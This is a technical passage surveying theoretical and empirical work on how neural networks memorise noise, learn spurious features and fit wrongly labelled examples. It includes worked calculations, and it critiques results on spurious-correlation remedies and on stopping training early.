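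To see how much ignoring rare examples can raise test error, suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and 20% of all data belong to rare types that each make up one example in 10,000. There are then 2,000 rare types. About 37% of them appear exactly once in the training set, and these types account for about 7.4% of new examples. If there are two equally common classes, a learner that ignores single odd examples can only guess on these and gets half of them wrong, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to its test error. A learner that memorises the single examples avoids most of this error if new examples of a type resemble the one it has seen.

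That last condition separates Feldman's argument from the two-patch model. In the two-patch model, a new example never resembles the noise of an old one, so the standard ReLU threshold only determines whether memorisation is harmless or harmful. Theorems about this model therefore can't explain the experiments by Feldman and Zhang that Xu and Chen cite, in which networks tended to memorise visually unusual images and the memorised images improved test accuracy.

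### Noise that differs between classes

In Xu and Chen's model, class k has a signal u_k and random noise A_k ζ, where the matrix A_k determines the directions in which the noise varies most. The noise is still orthogonal to all signals and has mean zero in every class, but its distribution now depends on the label through A_k.

Two quantities decide the outcome, and both follow from the way a trained ReLU network responds to fresh noise. The inner product of two noise vectors from classes k and j has a typical size of ‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F, where ‖·‖_F is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The neurons of class j have memorised the noise of the |S_j| training examples in that class. Chance overlaps with a new example from class k add up with random signs, so the response of these neurons is proportional to √|S_j|·‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F. The neurons of class k respond to the signal in proportion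 to |S_k|·‖u_k‖², and to the noise in proportion to √|S_k|·‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F. Comparing each of these with the response of class j and squaring gives

signal-to-noise condition: |S_k|²‖u_k‖⁴ / (|S_j|·‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F²)

noise correlation ratio: Γ = |S_k|·‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F² / (|S_j|·‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F²).

The theorem has a bound for each case, and all of them allow the training loss to become arbitrarily small:

- If the first quantity is large for every other class j, the test error on class k is small, and it falls exponentially as the quantity grows. With the same noise in all classes, this is the standard ReLU threshold again.
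- If Γ is large for every other class, the test error is small on the atypical examples of class k, even without a useful signal. The bound is a sum of terms exp(−c·L²·Γ), where c is a constant and L measures how atypical the examples are.
- If both are small for some other class, the test error on class k is at least a constant.

An example with two classes of 100 training examples each shows how the noise correlation ratio Γ works. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in all 10,000 directions, both norms are the same and Γ is 1. If the noise of each class instead has standard deviation 5 in 100 directions of its own and 1 in the rest, the squared norm is about 72,400 within a class and 14,800 between the classes, so Γ is 4.9. The class's own neurons then respond about 2.2 times as strongly as the others, even though each class has stronger noise in only 1% of the directions.

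Memorised noise can help classify a new example, even though its overlap with the example is as often negative as positive, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs. Different neurons have memorised different combinations of noise vectors, so some neurons of each class respond positively to almost any new example. Xu and Chen prove that at least a tenth of the neurons for the correct class do so, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of neurons grows. The positive responses are larger among the correct class's neurons, since these have memorised noise in the directions where the new example varies most.

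This result is weaker than it sounds because of its definition of an atypical example. Xu and Chen call an example atypical if the neurons of its own class respond to its noise at least L times as strongly as usual. Such examples are by definition the ones that memorisation helps most. Experiments would have to show whether a person would also call them unusual.

### Why more data in one class can hurt another

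Both quantities have the number of examples in class j in the denominator. In the example above, increasing class j from 100 to 500 examples reduces Γ from 4.9 to about 1. The neurons of class j then memorise five times as many noise vectors, so by chance they respond more strongly to the noise of every class. The signal-to-noise condition for class k also becomes five times harder to meet.

Xu and Chen conclude that accuracy on atypical examples of one class may fall when other classes grow. They base this mainly on an upper bound on the error, which can rise without the error itself rising. The third part of the theorem gives some support, because its lower bound eventually applies to a class with a weak signal if another class becomes large enough and the theorem's other conditions still hold. Xu and Chen relate the result to an experiment by Sagawa and co-authors, in which discarding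 part of the majority group reduced errors on the minority. The experiment matches the result only loosely, because its groups differed in a spurious feature as well as in class.

### Experiments on artificial and real data

Xu and Chen tested the theorem on artificial data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class. They varied the length of the signal from 0.001 to 3.8 and Γ from 1 to 1,400. Test accuracy rose with both, and at high values of Γ it was close to perfect even when the signal's length was near zero. The result was the same for Gaussian and uniform noise.

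In experiments with 10 to 200 examples per class, more data improved accuracy when the network had to rely on the signal but made little difference when it had to rely on the noise. The formulas predict this because, when all classes grow together, their sizes cancel in Γ but not in the signal-to-noise condition.

However, the experiment doesn't quite test the theorem, which requires the noise within a class to be spread over many directions. Xu and Chen raised Γ by stretching the noise along a single direction per class, and at the highest values that direction accounts for nearly all of the norm. A direction in which only one class varies strongly is also almost a second signal, apart from its random sign, so it is less surprising that the network could do without the first signal.

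For real images, they calculated the overlaps between classes in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found high noise correlation ratios. They also scored each training image by how much the squared norm of its class's covariance matrix falls when the image is removed, which can be calculated without training a network. The images with the highest scores were scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-recognise objects in CIFAR-10, so the mathematical notion of an atypical example roughly matches the ordinary one here.

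Finally, they removed either high-scoring or low-scoring images and trained standard networks (LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10) on the rest. Removing high-scoring images reduced test accuracy much more. This supports Feldman's view that unusual examples matter for generalisation. It is weaker evidence that memorisation is the mechanism, since losing the most varied images would probably also hurt a network that learned several signals per class and memorised nothing.

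## Adding a spurious feature that is easier to learn than the signal

The signal can outgrow stronger noise because all examples share it. It loses most of this advantage against a spurious feature, such as the wooden table under most of the cups, because nearly all examples also push the weights along the spurious direction. Only the minority group, the cups without a table and the shoes on a table, pushes the other way.

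Let λ be the minority group's share of the training data, between 0 and 1/2. A network that predicts from the spurious feature alone classifies every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly. With λ = 0.05, as in Waterbirds, its average accuracy is 95%, so high average accuracy doesn't show that a network has learned the signal. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature.

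Networks tend to learn a spurious feature first when it is "easier" than the signal, but "easier" has at least three meanings in the literature. The spurious feature can be a longer vector, have less noise around it, or be a simpler function of the input.

### A longer vector

For Deng and colleagues, easier means longer. In their three-patch data, the signal has length β_c along a unit vector v_c, and the spurious feature has length β_s along v_s. The activation is z³ for negative z as well, so the network needs no second layer to produce both signs. A gradient step changes a neuron's responses as follows:

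⟨w, v_c⟩ ← ⟨w, v_c⟩ + (3ηβ_c³/n) · (sum of gᵢ over all examples) · ⟨w, v_c⟩²

⟨w, v_s⟩ ← ⟨w, v_s⟩ + (3ηβ_s³/n) · (sum of gᵢ over the majority − sum over the minority) · ⟨w, v_s⟩²

This is the same explosive growth as for signal and noise with q = 3. At the start every gᵢ is 1/2, so the sums are n/2 and (1 − 2λ)n/2. The two starting responses have the same typical size, so the spurious feature grows faster if

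β_c³ < β_s³(1 − 2λ).

The factor 1 − 2λ is the majority's share minus the minority's. A spurious feature meets the condition if it is 4% longer than the signal when λ = 0.05, but it has to be 71% longer when λ = 0.4. If the signal is the longer vector, it grows faster regardless of the group sizes.

Deng and colleagues prove that after about 1/(ηβ_s³σ₀) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one neuron's response to v_s has reached order 1/β_s, while all responses to v_c are still of order σ₀, their initial size. The network's prediction then matches the spurious feature, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. In a simulation with λ = 0.02, a signal of length 0.2 and a spurious feature of length 1, the average accuracy was 97.7% and the worst-group accuracy 0%. When they swapped the two lengths, the network learned the signal from equally unbalanced data.

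The remedy, progressive data expansion, follows from the update rule. If both groups are equally large, the two sums in the spurious update cancel, so training starts on a small subset with equal groups and then adds the remaining examples a few at a time. On Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so the first subset contains 224 of the 4,795 training images. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%. The balanced start alone gave 86.0%, and the expansion raised this to 90.3%. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

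Deng and colleagues attribute the benefit of the expansion stage to momentum, a running average of past gradients that many training rules add to each step. Their simulation supports this only weakly. Clearing the momentum after the balanced start lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.0% to 92.5%, whereas adding all the remaining data at once lowered it to 74.2%. Learning the signal during the balanced start probably matters more, because the network then already fits most new examples, and their small factors gᵢ barely push the weights along the spurious direction. On Waterbirds, however, clearing the momentum did quickly lower accuracy.

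### Less noise around the feature

A spurious feature can also be easier to learn because it looks nearly the same in every example. In Colored MNIST, a tinted version of the MNIST digits, the colour of a class varies much less than the shape of its digits. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a noise-to-signal ratio for each feature, which is the standard deviation of the noise along the feature divided by the feature's length. The paper writes R_c for the signal's ratio and R_s for the spurious feature's.

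Their inputs have no patches, and they train both layers of the network with squared loss. The analysis relies on a 2020 result by Hu and co-authors that such a network stays close to a linear model for roughly the first d·log d/η steps. This requires more training examples than dimensions, whereas work on benign overfitting usually assumes the opposite.

In the earliest steps, both features' contributions to the output grow linearly with time. When the two classes are the same size, the signal's contribution is proportional to ‖v_c‖² and the spurious feature's to (1 − 2λ)‖v_s‖². Comparing the two gives nearly the condition of Deng and colleagues, with squares in place of cubes, so which feature leads still depends on their lengths. But because growth is linear here, a small lead doesn't turn into a large one.

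Noise becomes important at the end of the near-linear phase, when the linear model has converged. At that point, the signal contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output for a majority-group example, whose target is +1 or −1. With R_c = 1 and R_s = 0.1, this bound is 0.14. The contribution is small because ordinary least squares gives more weight to the more reliable measurement, which in the training data is the spurious feature. For example, if a linear rule has to predict y from two measurements, y plus noise of size 1 and y plus noise of size 0.1, the best weights are about 0.01 and 0.98.

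That explanation works only if the minority group is tiny, so the theorem requires its share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. The proof also assumes that the linear approximation still holds when the network receives one feature alone, such as a colour without a digit. Yang and colleagues checked this assumption on Colored MNIST but did not prove it.

A more useful result doesn't need this extra assumption. Early in training, the spurious feature pushes the output towards the correct label on majority examples and away from it on minority examples. If the majority is much larger and the spurious feature is strong enough, the output alone separates nearly all examples of the two groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar result in the lazy regime. If the strength of the spurious feature multiplied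 by 1 − 2λ exceeds the strength of the signal, the expected output early in training gives majority examples a loss below log 2 and minority examples a loss above it. A loss of log 2 corresponds to an output of zero, so the network initially misclassifies the minority.

### A simpler function

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, remove differences in length and noise by using inputs in which each coordinate is +1 or −1. The signal is a parity, the product of a fixed set of coordinates, and the spurious feature is a parity of fewer, different coordinates. A parity's degree is the number of coordinates in the product. A high-degree parity is hard to learn because knowing all but one of its coordinates does not help predict the product.

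The spurious feature already has an advantage in the first gradient. Qiu and colleagues calculate how much larger this gradient is for the weights of coordinates in the signal or the spurious feature than for those of irrelevant coordinates. For a neuron with equal starting weights, 21 coordinates, a signal of degree 10, a spurious feature of degree 4 and λ = 0.1, their formula gives a difference about 16 times as large for the spurious coordinates as for the signal's.

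Their experiments mostly used a two-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons, which received fresh examples at every step. They report four findings.

**A simpler spurious feature delays the signal.** A network that has learned only the spurious feature minimizes its loss by outputting log((1 − λ)/λ) in the direction of that feature. At this output, gᵢ is λ for majority examples and 1 − λ for minority examples, so its average falls from the initial 1/2 to 2λ(1 − λ). This multiplies the push along the signal by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.64 at λ = 0.2, 0.36 at λ = 0.1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.01. In the experiments, the time needed to learn the signal hardly changed until the majority reached about 80% of the data, then rose steeply. Even with a 99% majority, the network eventually learned the signal perfectly.

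The 0% worst-group accuracy in Deng and colleagues' simulation may therefore reflect a run that stopped on a long plateau. With λ = 0.02 the factor is 0.08, and the signal was already growing slowly because of its length. Their growth equation suggests that the signal would need about 1,500 times as long to escape as the spurious feature did.

**Different neurons learn the two features.** With a signal of degree 10 and a spurious feature of degree 4, nearly all neurons that learned the spurious coordinates kept relying on them, and other neurons later learned the signal. A partial proof explains why the first group doesn't learn the signal too. When a neuron's weights on the spurious coordinates are large enough, those coordinates alone determine whether it is active, and the average gradient on its signal coordinates is zero. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in a ResNet-50 trained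 on Waterbirds. A classifier for the birds relied on 135 neurons in the last hidden layer and a classifier for the backgrounds relied on 72, with only 6 in common.

**The network keeps the spurious feature after learning the signal.** It forgot the feature only when the correlation was weak, with a majority of around 60%. It keeps the feature because a little reliance on it still lowers the loss as long as the signal's output is finite. Qiu and colleagues write that the best amount of reliance goes to zero as the signal's output grows, but minimising their formula at a fixed, large signal output gives a limit of ½·log((1 − λ)/λ), or 1.1 at λ = 0.1. That is half the value before the network learned the signal, so the argument for persistence is stronger than they claim.

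The network learned the spurious feature and the signal one after the other when both were parities, but it learned parts of both at the same time when both were staircase functions. A staircase function is the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which learning the easy first term helps the network learn the next.

### The XOR signal with a linear spurious feature

Qiu and colleagues prove only parts of this account, and for some of those parts they assume that the network has already split in two. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training from random initialization, with a degree-2 parity as the signal and a degree-1 parity as the spurious feature. Each input has d coordinates of ±1. The label is the XOR function y = −x₁x₂, and the spurious feature x₃ equals y on a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The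 other coordinates are random.

Each neuron of the two-layer ReLU network starts with a weight vector w of length θ and an output weight a of +θ or −θ, and training changes both. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a fresh batch of examples at every step, so no example occurs twice and the network can't memorise noise. The loss is twice the logistic loss.

#### Sign alignment and exponential growth

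Consider the weight w₃ on the spurious coordinate. About half of all examples activate the neuron, and the product y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ on average, so early in training a step changes w₃ by about

ηa(1/2 − λ).

The direction in which w₃ moves depends only on the sign of a. If w₃ starts with the opposite sign, it soon crosses zero. In one of the simulations, d was 100, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.1. A typical starting value of w₃ is θ/√d = 0.1θ and each step moves it by 0.02θ, so alignment takes about five steps. In general, alignment takes on the order of √(log d/d)/η steps.

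Once the signs agree, each of the two weights grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially at a rate of 1/2 − λ per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. At λ = 0.1 they double every 1.7 units, or 35 steps. After about another (log log d)/η steps, w₃ is much larger than all the neuron's other weights combined, and the network predicts x₃ on almost every input.

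The signal weight also grows exponentially in this phase, but its initial gradient is much smaller. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the label, so a neuron's gradient along the signal comes only from examples where its small signal component determines whether it is active. The share of such examples is proportional to that component, so the initial gradient is of order θ/√d, compared with θ for the spurious weight. This makes it about 10 times smaller for d = 100 and about 100 times smaller for d = 10,000.

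#### Suppression of the signal

In the next phase, which takes up most of training, a and w₃ are nearly equal in size. The margin y·f(x) is close to the average of w₃² on majority examples and to its negative on minority examples. If γ̄ is this average and ψ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the spurious weight follows

w₃ ← w₃ + ηw₃(1 − λ − ψ(γ̄)).

Learning of the spurious feature slows as the margin rises and stops when the margin reaches γ̄ = log((1 − λ)/λ). Qiu and colleagues found that this is also the best output for a network that uses only the spurious feature.

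Two effects hold back the signal. The factors gᵢ of the majority examples fall exponentially with the margin, so most of the data barely contributes to the gradient. And because w₃ is so large, x₃ alone almost always determines whether a neuron is active, which removes the mechanism that made the signal weight grow before. The minority examples still have factors close to 1, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

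#### The theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that at the end of this phase, with probability close to 1, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where d is the dimension and C is a large constant. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group.

By then, the network has seen enough data to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. Earlier work by Margalit Glasgow showed that a number of examples proportional to d, up to powers of log d, is enough. If θ is one over a power of log d, the number of examples in the new theorem matches this up to log log factors. If θ is one over a power of d, the network sees far more data and still doesn't learn the signal, although LaBonte and Muthukumar note that such a small initialization also slows learning of the signal.

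The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d. The proof follows training until γ̄ reaches about log log d, where ψ(γ̄) is roughly 1 − 1/log d. The spurious weight is still growing at that point only if λ is smaller than 1/log d, which is 0.14 for d = 1,000 and 0.07 for d = 1,000,000. But the condition is about the limit of large d, so it doesn't determine whether any particular λ is small enough.

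The result also describes only one moment in training, and the network might still learn the signal later. It applies to plain SGD, and other optimizers, such as Adam or Muon, can change how much a network relies on a spurious feature.

### When the minority is a fixed share of the data

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied constant λ in simulations with 10 neurons, 100 dimensions and batches of 5,000 examples. When λ was small, the margin on the minority group stayed strongly negative. When λ was larger, several neurons began to learn the signal around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. As in the experiments with parities, neurons with large signal weights had small spurious weights and vice versa, and the spurious feature never disappeared completely. A larger λ gave a larger signal subnetwork.

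In these runs the spurious weights first rose and then fell. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the weights overshoot the point where growth stops. With small steps, however, w₃ approaches that point from below without crossing it. The growing signal is a more likely cause of the fall, since it fits the majority examples and leaves the minority examples to push against the spurious feature.

For a rough estimate of when the signal takes over, they reduce the network to a single neuron with one spurious and one signal weight. Suppose the spurious weight has settled at √γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), and the signal weight s₀ is still tiny. The average gᵢ is 2λ(1 − λ), and the neuron's large output weight multiplies the effect by γ*. The signal weight then grows exponentially at rate

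R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*,

and it overtakes the spurious weight after a time of log(√γ*/s₀)/R. The table uses s₀ = 0.001, a typical starting value in the simulations with θ = 0.01 and d = 100.

| Minority share λ | Spurious margin γ* | Growth rate R of the signal | Time until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

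Reducing λ from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the time little, because a larger output weight offsets the weaker push from the data. Below 0.1, the time rises almost in inverse proportion to λ. With η = 0.05, 18 units of time are about 370 steps. The spurious weight takes roughly another 250 steps to get from 0.01 to its settled value, so the total is of the same order as the 500 steps in the simulations.

This calculation covers only one neuron and is not a theorem about the network. In it, the spurious feature builds up a large output weight, which then speeds up the signal's growth in the same neuron, but in the simulations the signal grew mainly in neurons where the spurious weight was small. The calculation also ignores how x₃ affects whether a neuron is active. It probably gives the right trend with λ, but its exact times are not very reliable.

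### Two remedies and the assumptions behind them

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains a first network for a short time and collects the examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network, giving these examples more weight. The method assumes that at some point in the first network's training, most of the misclassified examples are from the minority group. Deep Feature Reweighting (Kirichenko et al., 2023) keeps a trained network and retrains only its last layer on data with groups of equal size. This method assumes that the network has learned the signal in its hidden layers, even if its predictions rely on the spurious feature.

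Both often work on standard benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracies that Deng and colleagues compiled from their own runs and earlier papers. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
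|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting, on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting, on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Just Train Twice assumes that the examples its first network misclassifies are the minority group. For XOR with a small λ, this is true with rare exceptions once the spurious weights dominate. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network should therefore train at least until the early phases end. With a constant λ, it should also stop before the signal takes over, because it then starts to classify the minority correctly. In the one-neuron calculation, this happens much sooner at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 0.01, so the method should be more sensitive to timing when the minority is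 larger.

The assumption can fail if the spurious feature is only slightly simpler than the signal. Qiu and colleagues tested a staircase signal of degree 14 with a spurious staircase of degree 10. The overlap between the examples the method selected and the true minority group (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped training the first network. Retraining with the best selection among the methods they compared gave a worst-group accuracy of 42%. They argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how well such methods work because the spurious features in those benchmarks are unusually simple.

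Yang and colleagues also use a first network early in its training, but they cluster its outputs instead of listing its errors, then sample each cluster equally often. They tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spurious features. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 55.8% for Just Train Twice, which tended to reduce reliance on one spurious feature and increase it on the other. Fazla and Hashemi raise a problem for any method that selects examples by their loss. A high loss early in training mainly indicates that an example lacks the spurious feature, so these methods can't distinguish an unusual bird from an ordinary one on the wrong background.

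The evidence on Deep Feature Reweighting depends more on λ. For parities with λ = 0.1, the average last-layer weight of the signal neurons was 1.58 times that of the spurious neurons before retraining. Retraining the last layer raised this ratio to 3.56 on the original data and to 57 on balanced data. The method thus works here by switching off the spurious subnetwork. This requires a signal subnetwork, which exists in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger constant λ.

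Under the theorem's conditions, the network doesn't learn the XOR signal, and retraining the last layer should fail. The weight on the spurious feature x₃ dominates in every neuron, so for almost all inputs x₃ alone determines which neurons are active. For a fixed value of x₃, the output is then a linear function of the other coordinates whatever the last-layer weights are, and no linear function can compute XOR.

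Pretraining may explain why the method does well on Waterbirds despite the dataset's small minority group. The networks in these benchmarks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Qiu and colleagues note that such networks often already represent the signal well when training on the new data begins. Networks that start from random weights do not learn to recognize the birds at all.

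## Wrong labels and when to stop training

In data with a spurious feature, the minority examples push against that feature. An example with a wrong label pushes against the signal itself, because a cup labelled as a shoe still contains +μ. For a ReLU network, the update rule for the signal coefficient becomes

γᵣ ← γᵣ + (η‖μ‖²/nm) · (sum of gᵢ over correct labels − sum of gᵢ over flipped labels),

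where both sums run over the examples that activate neuron r through their signal patch.

The noise coefficients have no such conflict, since each noise vector occurs in only one example. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han and colleagues show that the product of an example's label and the network's output, which determines its loss, is approximately

- γ̄ + ρ̄ᵢ if the label is correct,
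- ρ̄ᵢ − γ̄ if the label is flipped.

ρ̄ᵢ is the average of ρ over the neurons of the labelled class, and γ̄ is the average of γ over the neurons of the true class. The network therefore fits an example with a flipped label once ρ̄ᵢ exceeds γ̄, so it must memorise more if it responds more strongly to the signal.

### The order in which the network fits correct and flipped examples

Han and colleagues analyse the case where n·SNR² is of constant order, so that signal and noise coefficients grow to similar sizes. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network goes through two stages:

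1. After about nm/(ησ_p²d) steps, the signal coefficients are larger than the noise coefficients. The network classifies all correctly labelled examples correctly and also assigns every flipped example to its true class, so it gets all the flipped labels "wrong".
2. Within about nm/(ηεσ_p²d) steps, up to logarithms, the training loss falls to ε. The network still fits the correct labels, and it has now memorised a constant share of the flipped ones.

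The share of flipped labels that the network has memorised approaches 100% as the training loss falls. A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so at a training loss of 0.01, at most 1.4% of all examples are misclassified. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the network has by then memorised at least 85% of them.

The factors gᵢ explain the order. Suppose a share p of the labels in each class is flipped, and write g_c and g_f for the factors of correctly labelled and flipped examples. Averaging the update rules over neurons and treating the steps as continuous gives

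γ̄′ = n·SNR² · [(1 − p)g_c − p·g_f], ρ̄_c′ = g_c, ρ̄_f′ = g_f,

where one unit of time is 2nm/(ησ_p²d) steps. At the start all factors are 1/2, so the signal coefficient grows n·SNR²(1 − 2p) times as fast as the noise coefficients. If this number is above 1, the output on a flipped example first moves towards the true class. If it is below 1, memorisation wins on every example from the beginning and there is no separate first stage.

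The table follows these equations for n·SNR² = 5 and p = 0.1. A factor above 0.5 means the network's output disagrees with the label.

| Time | Signal γ̄ | Noise ρ̄, correct label | Noise ρ̄, flipped label | g, correct label | g, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0.57 | 1.73 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.95 | 3.83 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
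| 100 | 3.92 | 1.76 | 7.95 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

By time 1, the network fits the correctly labelled examples fairly well, and their factors have dropped to 0.20. The gradients from the flipped examples have grown, so their noise coefficients grow three times as fast as those of the correctly labelled examples. At about time 2.9, the flipped examples' noise coefficients overtake the signal coefficient, and the network begins to output their wrong labels.

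The signal coefficient keeps growing in this example because the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones nine to one. With a larger n·SNR², the flipped examples can outweigh the correctly labeled ones for a while and make the coefficient shrink. Han and colleagues argue that it can't fall below zero, because as it shrinks, the two factors move closer together until the correctly labeled examples outweigh the flipped ones again.

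A similar order appears even without feature learning. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a linear classifier in high dimensions first learns to predict the true labels, even on wrongly labelled examples, and memorises the wrong labels later.

The two-stage theorem allows a constant flip rate, but its proof requires that rate to be very small. The example constants in the proof allow a flip rate of at most 0.57% and require n·SNR² to lie between 5.24 and 5.49. The upper limit of 5.49 seems to come from a base-10 logarithm where the natural logarithm belongs. With the natural logarithm, the same constants allow n·SNR² up to about 20.

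### Experiments on artificial data and photographs

Han and colleagues tested the two stages with 10% of the labels wrong, well outside those flip rates. Their artificial data had 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 20 and noise of standard deviation 1, which gives n·SNR² = 20. During 200 steps of gradient descent, accuracy on the flipped labels dropped to zero and then rose. The largest signal coefficient was at first larger than the noise coefficients of the flipped examples, but they later overtook it. When all the labels were correct, the signal coefficient stayed larger than the noise coefficients throughout.

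They also trained a VGG network on the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped labels again fell early and later climbed to 100%. A method that attributes the network's output to individual pixels highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41. At epochs 81 and 121, it highlighted scattered background pixels instead.

Test accuracy stayed below that of a second network trained on correct labels, so the wrong labels lowered it. But this comparison doesn't show that memorising them in stage two caused the drop. Flipped labels also weaken the gradient along the signal in stage one, so the two networks differ from the first step.

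### Stopping early and keeping only small-loss examples

The end of stage one is a good time to stop training, because the network has learned the signal but has not yet reproduced any wrong label. It is also a good time to look for wrong labels. Han and colleagues prove that, at this point, every correctly labelled example has a loss below log 2 and every example with a flipped label has a loss above it. This supports the common practice of small-loss selection, which continues training only on examples with a small loss.

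In the worked example, the losses at time 1 are 0.22 for examples with correct labels and 0.97 for those with flipped labels. At time 10 they are 0.04 and 0.21, so the fixed cut-off no longer finds any flipped examples. Ranking the examples by loss would still separate the two groups, at least in this simplified calculation, where all examples in a group behave alike.

When the data has a spurious feature, small-loss selection also discards correctly labelled minority examples, a problem that can't appear in the two-patch model. Just Train Twice gives these same examples more weight. The loss alone isn't enough to tell whether an example should be discarded or given more weight.

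Nobody can calculate the end of stage one for a real dataset, so Han and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out validation data peaks. The validation labels don't need to be clean if the errors are random flips. If a two-class network has true accuracy A, its expected accuracy on labels flipped with probability p is p + (1 − 2p)A, which increases with A when p is below 1/2. The Label Wave method from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) chooses a stopping point without a validation set.

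*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares rules for when to stop training fully connected networks. For label-noise rates up to 40%, stopping at the peak of a complexity measure gave test accuracy 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points below the best epoch's. Label Wave and a validation set with noisy labels did about equally well, and they did better than the complexity rule at rates of 60% and 80%. On clean data, the complexity rule stopped too soon and lost 1.9 points.

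The results above are for labels that stay wrong throughout training. Huang and colleagues show that, for a training rule covered in a later section, flipping a new set of labels at every step can instead suppress memorisation.

### Whether the second stage harms predictions on new examples

Han and colleagues also prove that the test error at the end of stage two is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, so at least 5% if both rates are 10%. They measure errors against the true class, so the best possible error is zero. At the end of stage one, the error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for a constant C′, which is tiny. This apparently strong case for stopping early depends on an unusual choice of test data.

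In Han and colleagues' test inputs, the noise patch is the sum of a fresh noise vector and one drawn at random from the training set. The lower bound follows almost directly. With probability p/2, a new cup receives the noise of a training cup whose label was flipped. The shoe neurons have memorised that noise strongly enough to outweigh the signal, so the network classifies the new cup as a shoe. Han and colleagues intend the reused vectors to represent spurious features that occur in both training and test data. That would suit photographs whose exact backgrounds recur, but noise vectors never recur in the standard two-patch model.

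With fresh noise alone, the outcome is probably different. The ReLU threshold depends on n·d·SNR⁴, which equals (n·SNR²)² · d/n. If n·SNR² is constant, this is of order d/n, which is at least of order n because the theorem requires d to be at least of order n². For n = 100, d = 10,000 and n·SNR² = 5, it is 2,500, well within the benign range.

The threshold calculation assumes that all noise coefficients have similar sizes, but in stage two those of the flipped examples are much larger. The coefficients in the earlier table allow a more careful estimate. At time 1, with these values of n and d, a neuron's response to the signal is about 31 times the typical size of its response to fresh noise. The ratio falls to 16 at time 10 and 13 at time 100, then levels off near 11. Memorising the flipped labels makes the network more sensitive to noise, but it still makes practically no errors at a ratio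 of 11.

The two theorems on flipped labels therefore don't contradict each other:

| | Han and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| n·SNR² | Constant order | Smaller than a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps |
| Flip rate | Small constant in the proof | Small constant |
| Noise in a test input | A training noise vector plus fresh noise | Fresh noise only |
| Errors measured against | The true class | The label, which may be flipped |
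| Test error after fitting the training data | At least half the smaller flip rate | Close to the flip rate p, the best possible, if n·d·SNR⁴ is large |

Neither theorem covers fresh noise at a constant n·SNR². Kou and colleagues found benign overfitting in a simulation with 100 dimensions and a signal length of 5, where n·SNR² and d/n are both 5. Because d/n is so small, the estimated ratio for a single neuron falls from 7 at time 1 to about 3 at time 100. With a smaller d/n or a weaker signal, the same loss of sensitivity would start to cause mistakes, and stopping early should then help on fresh noise as well.

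### Whether real networks benefit from stopping early

In experiments on real images, stopping early helped some networks but not others. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*) trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs in CIFAR-10. They added 1,400 automobiles with random cat or dog labels, which a network can only memorise, and measured test error on new cats and dogs. Small or shallow networks, and networks with fixed features, got worse late in training as they fitted the automobiles. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best test error only after fitting every random label. The pattern was the same with data augmentation, with a different loss, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

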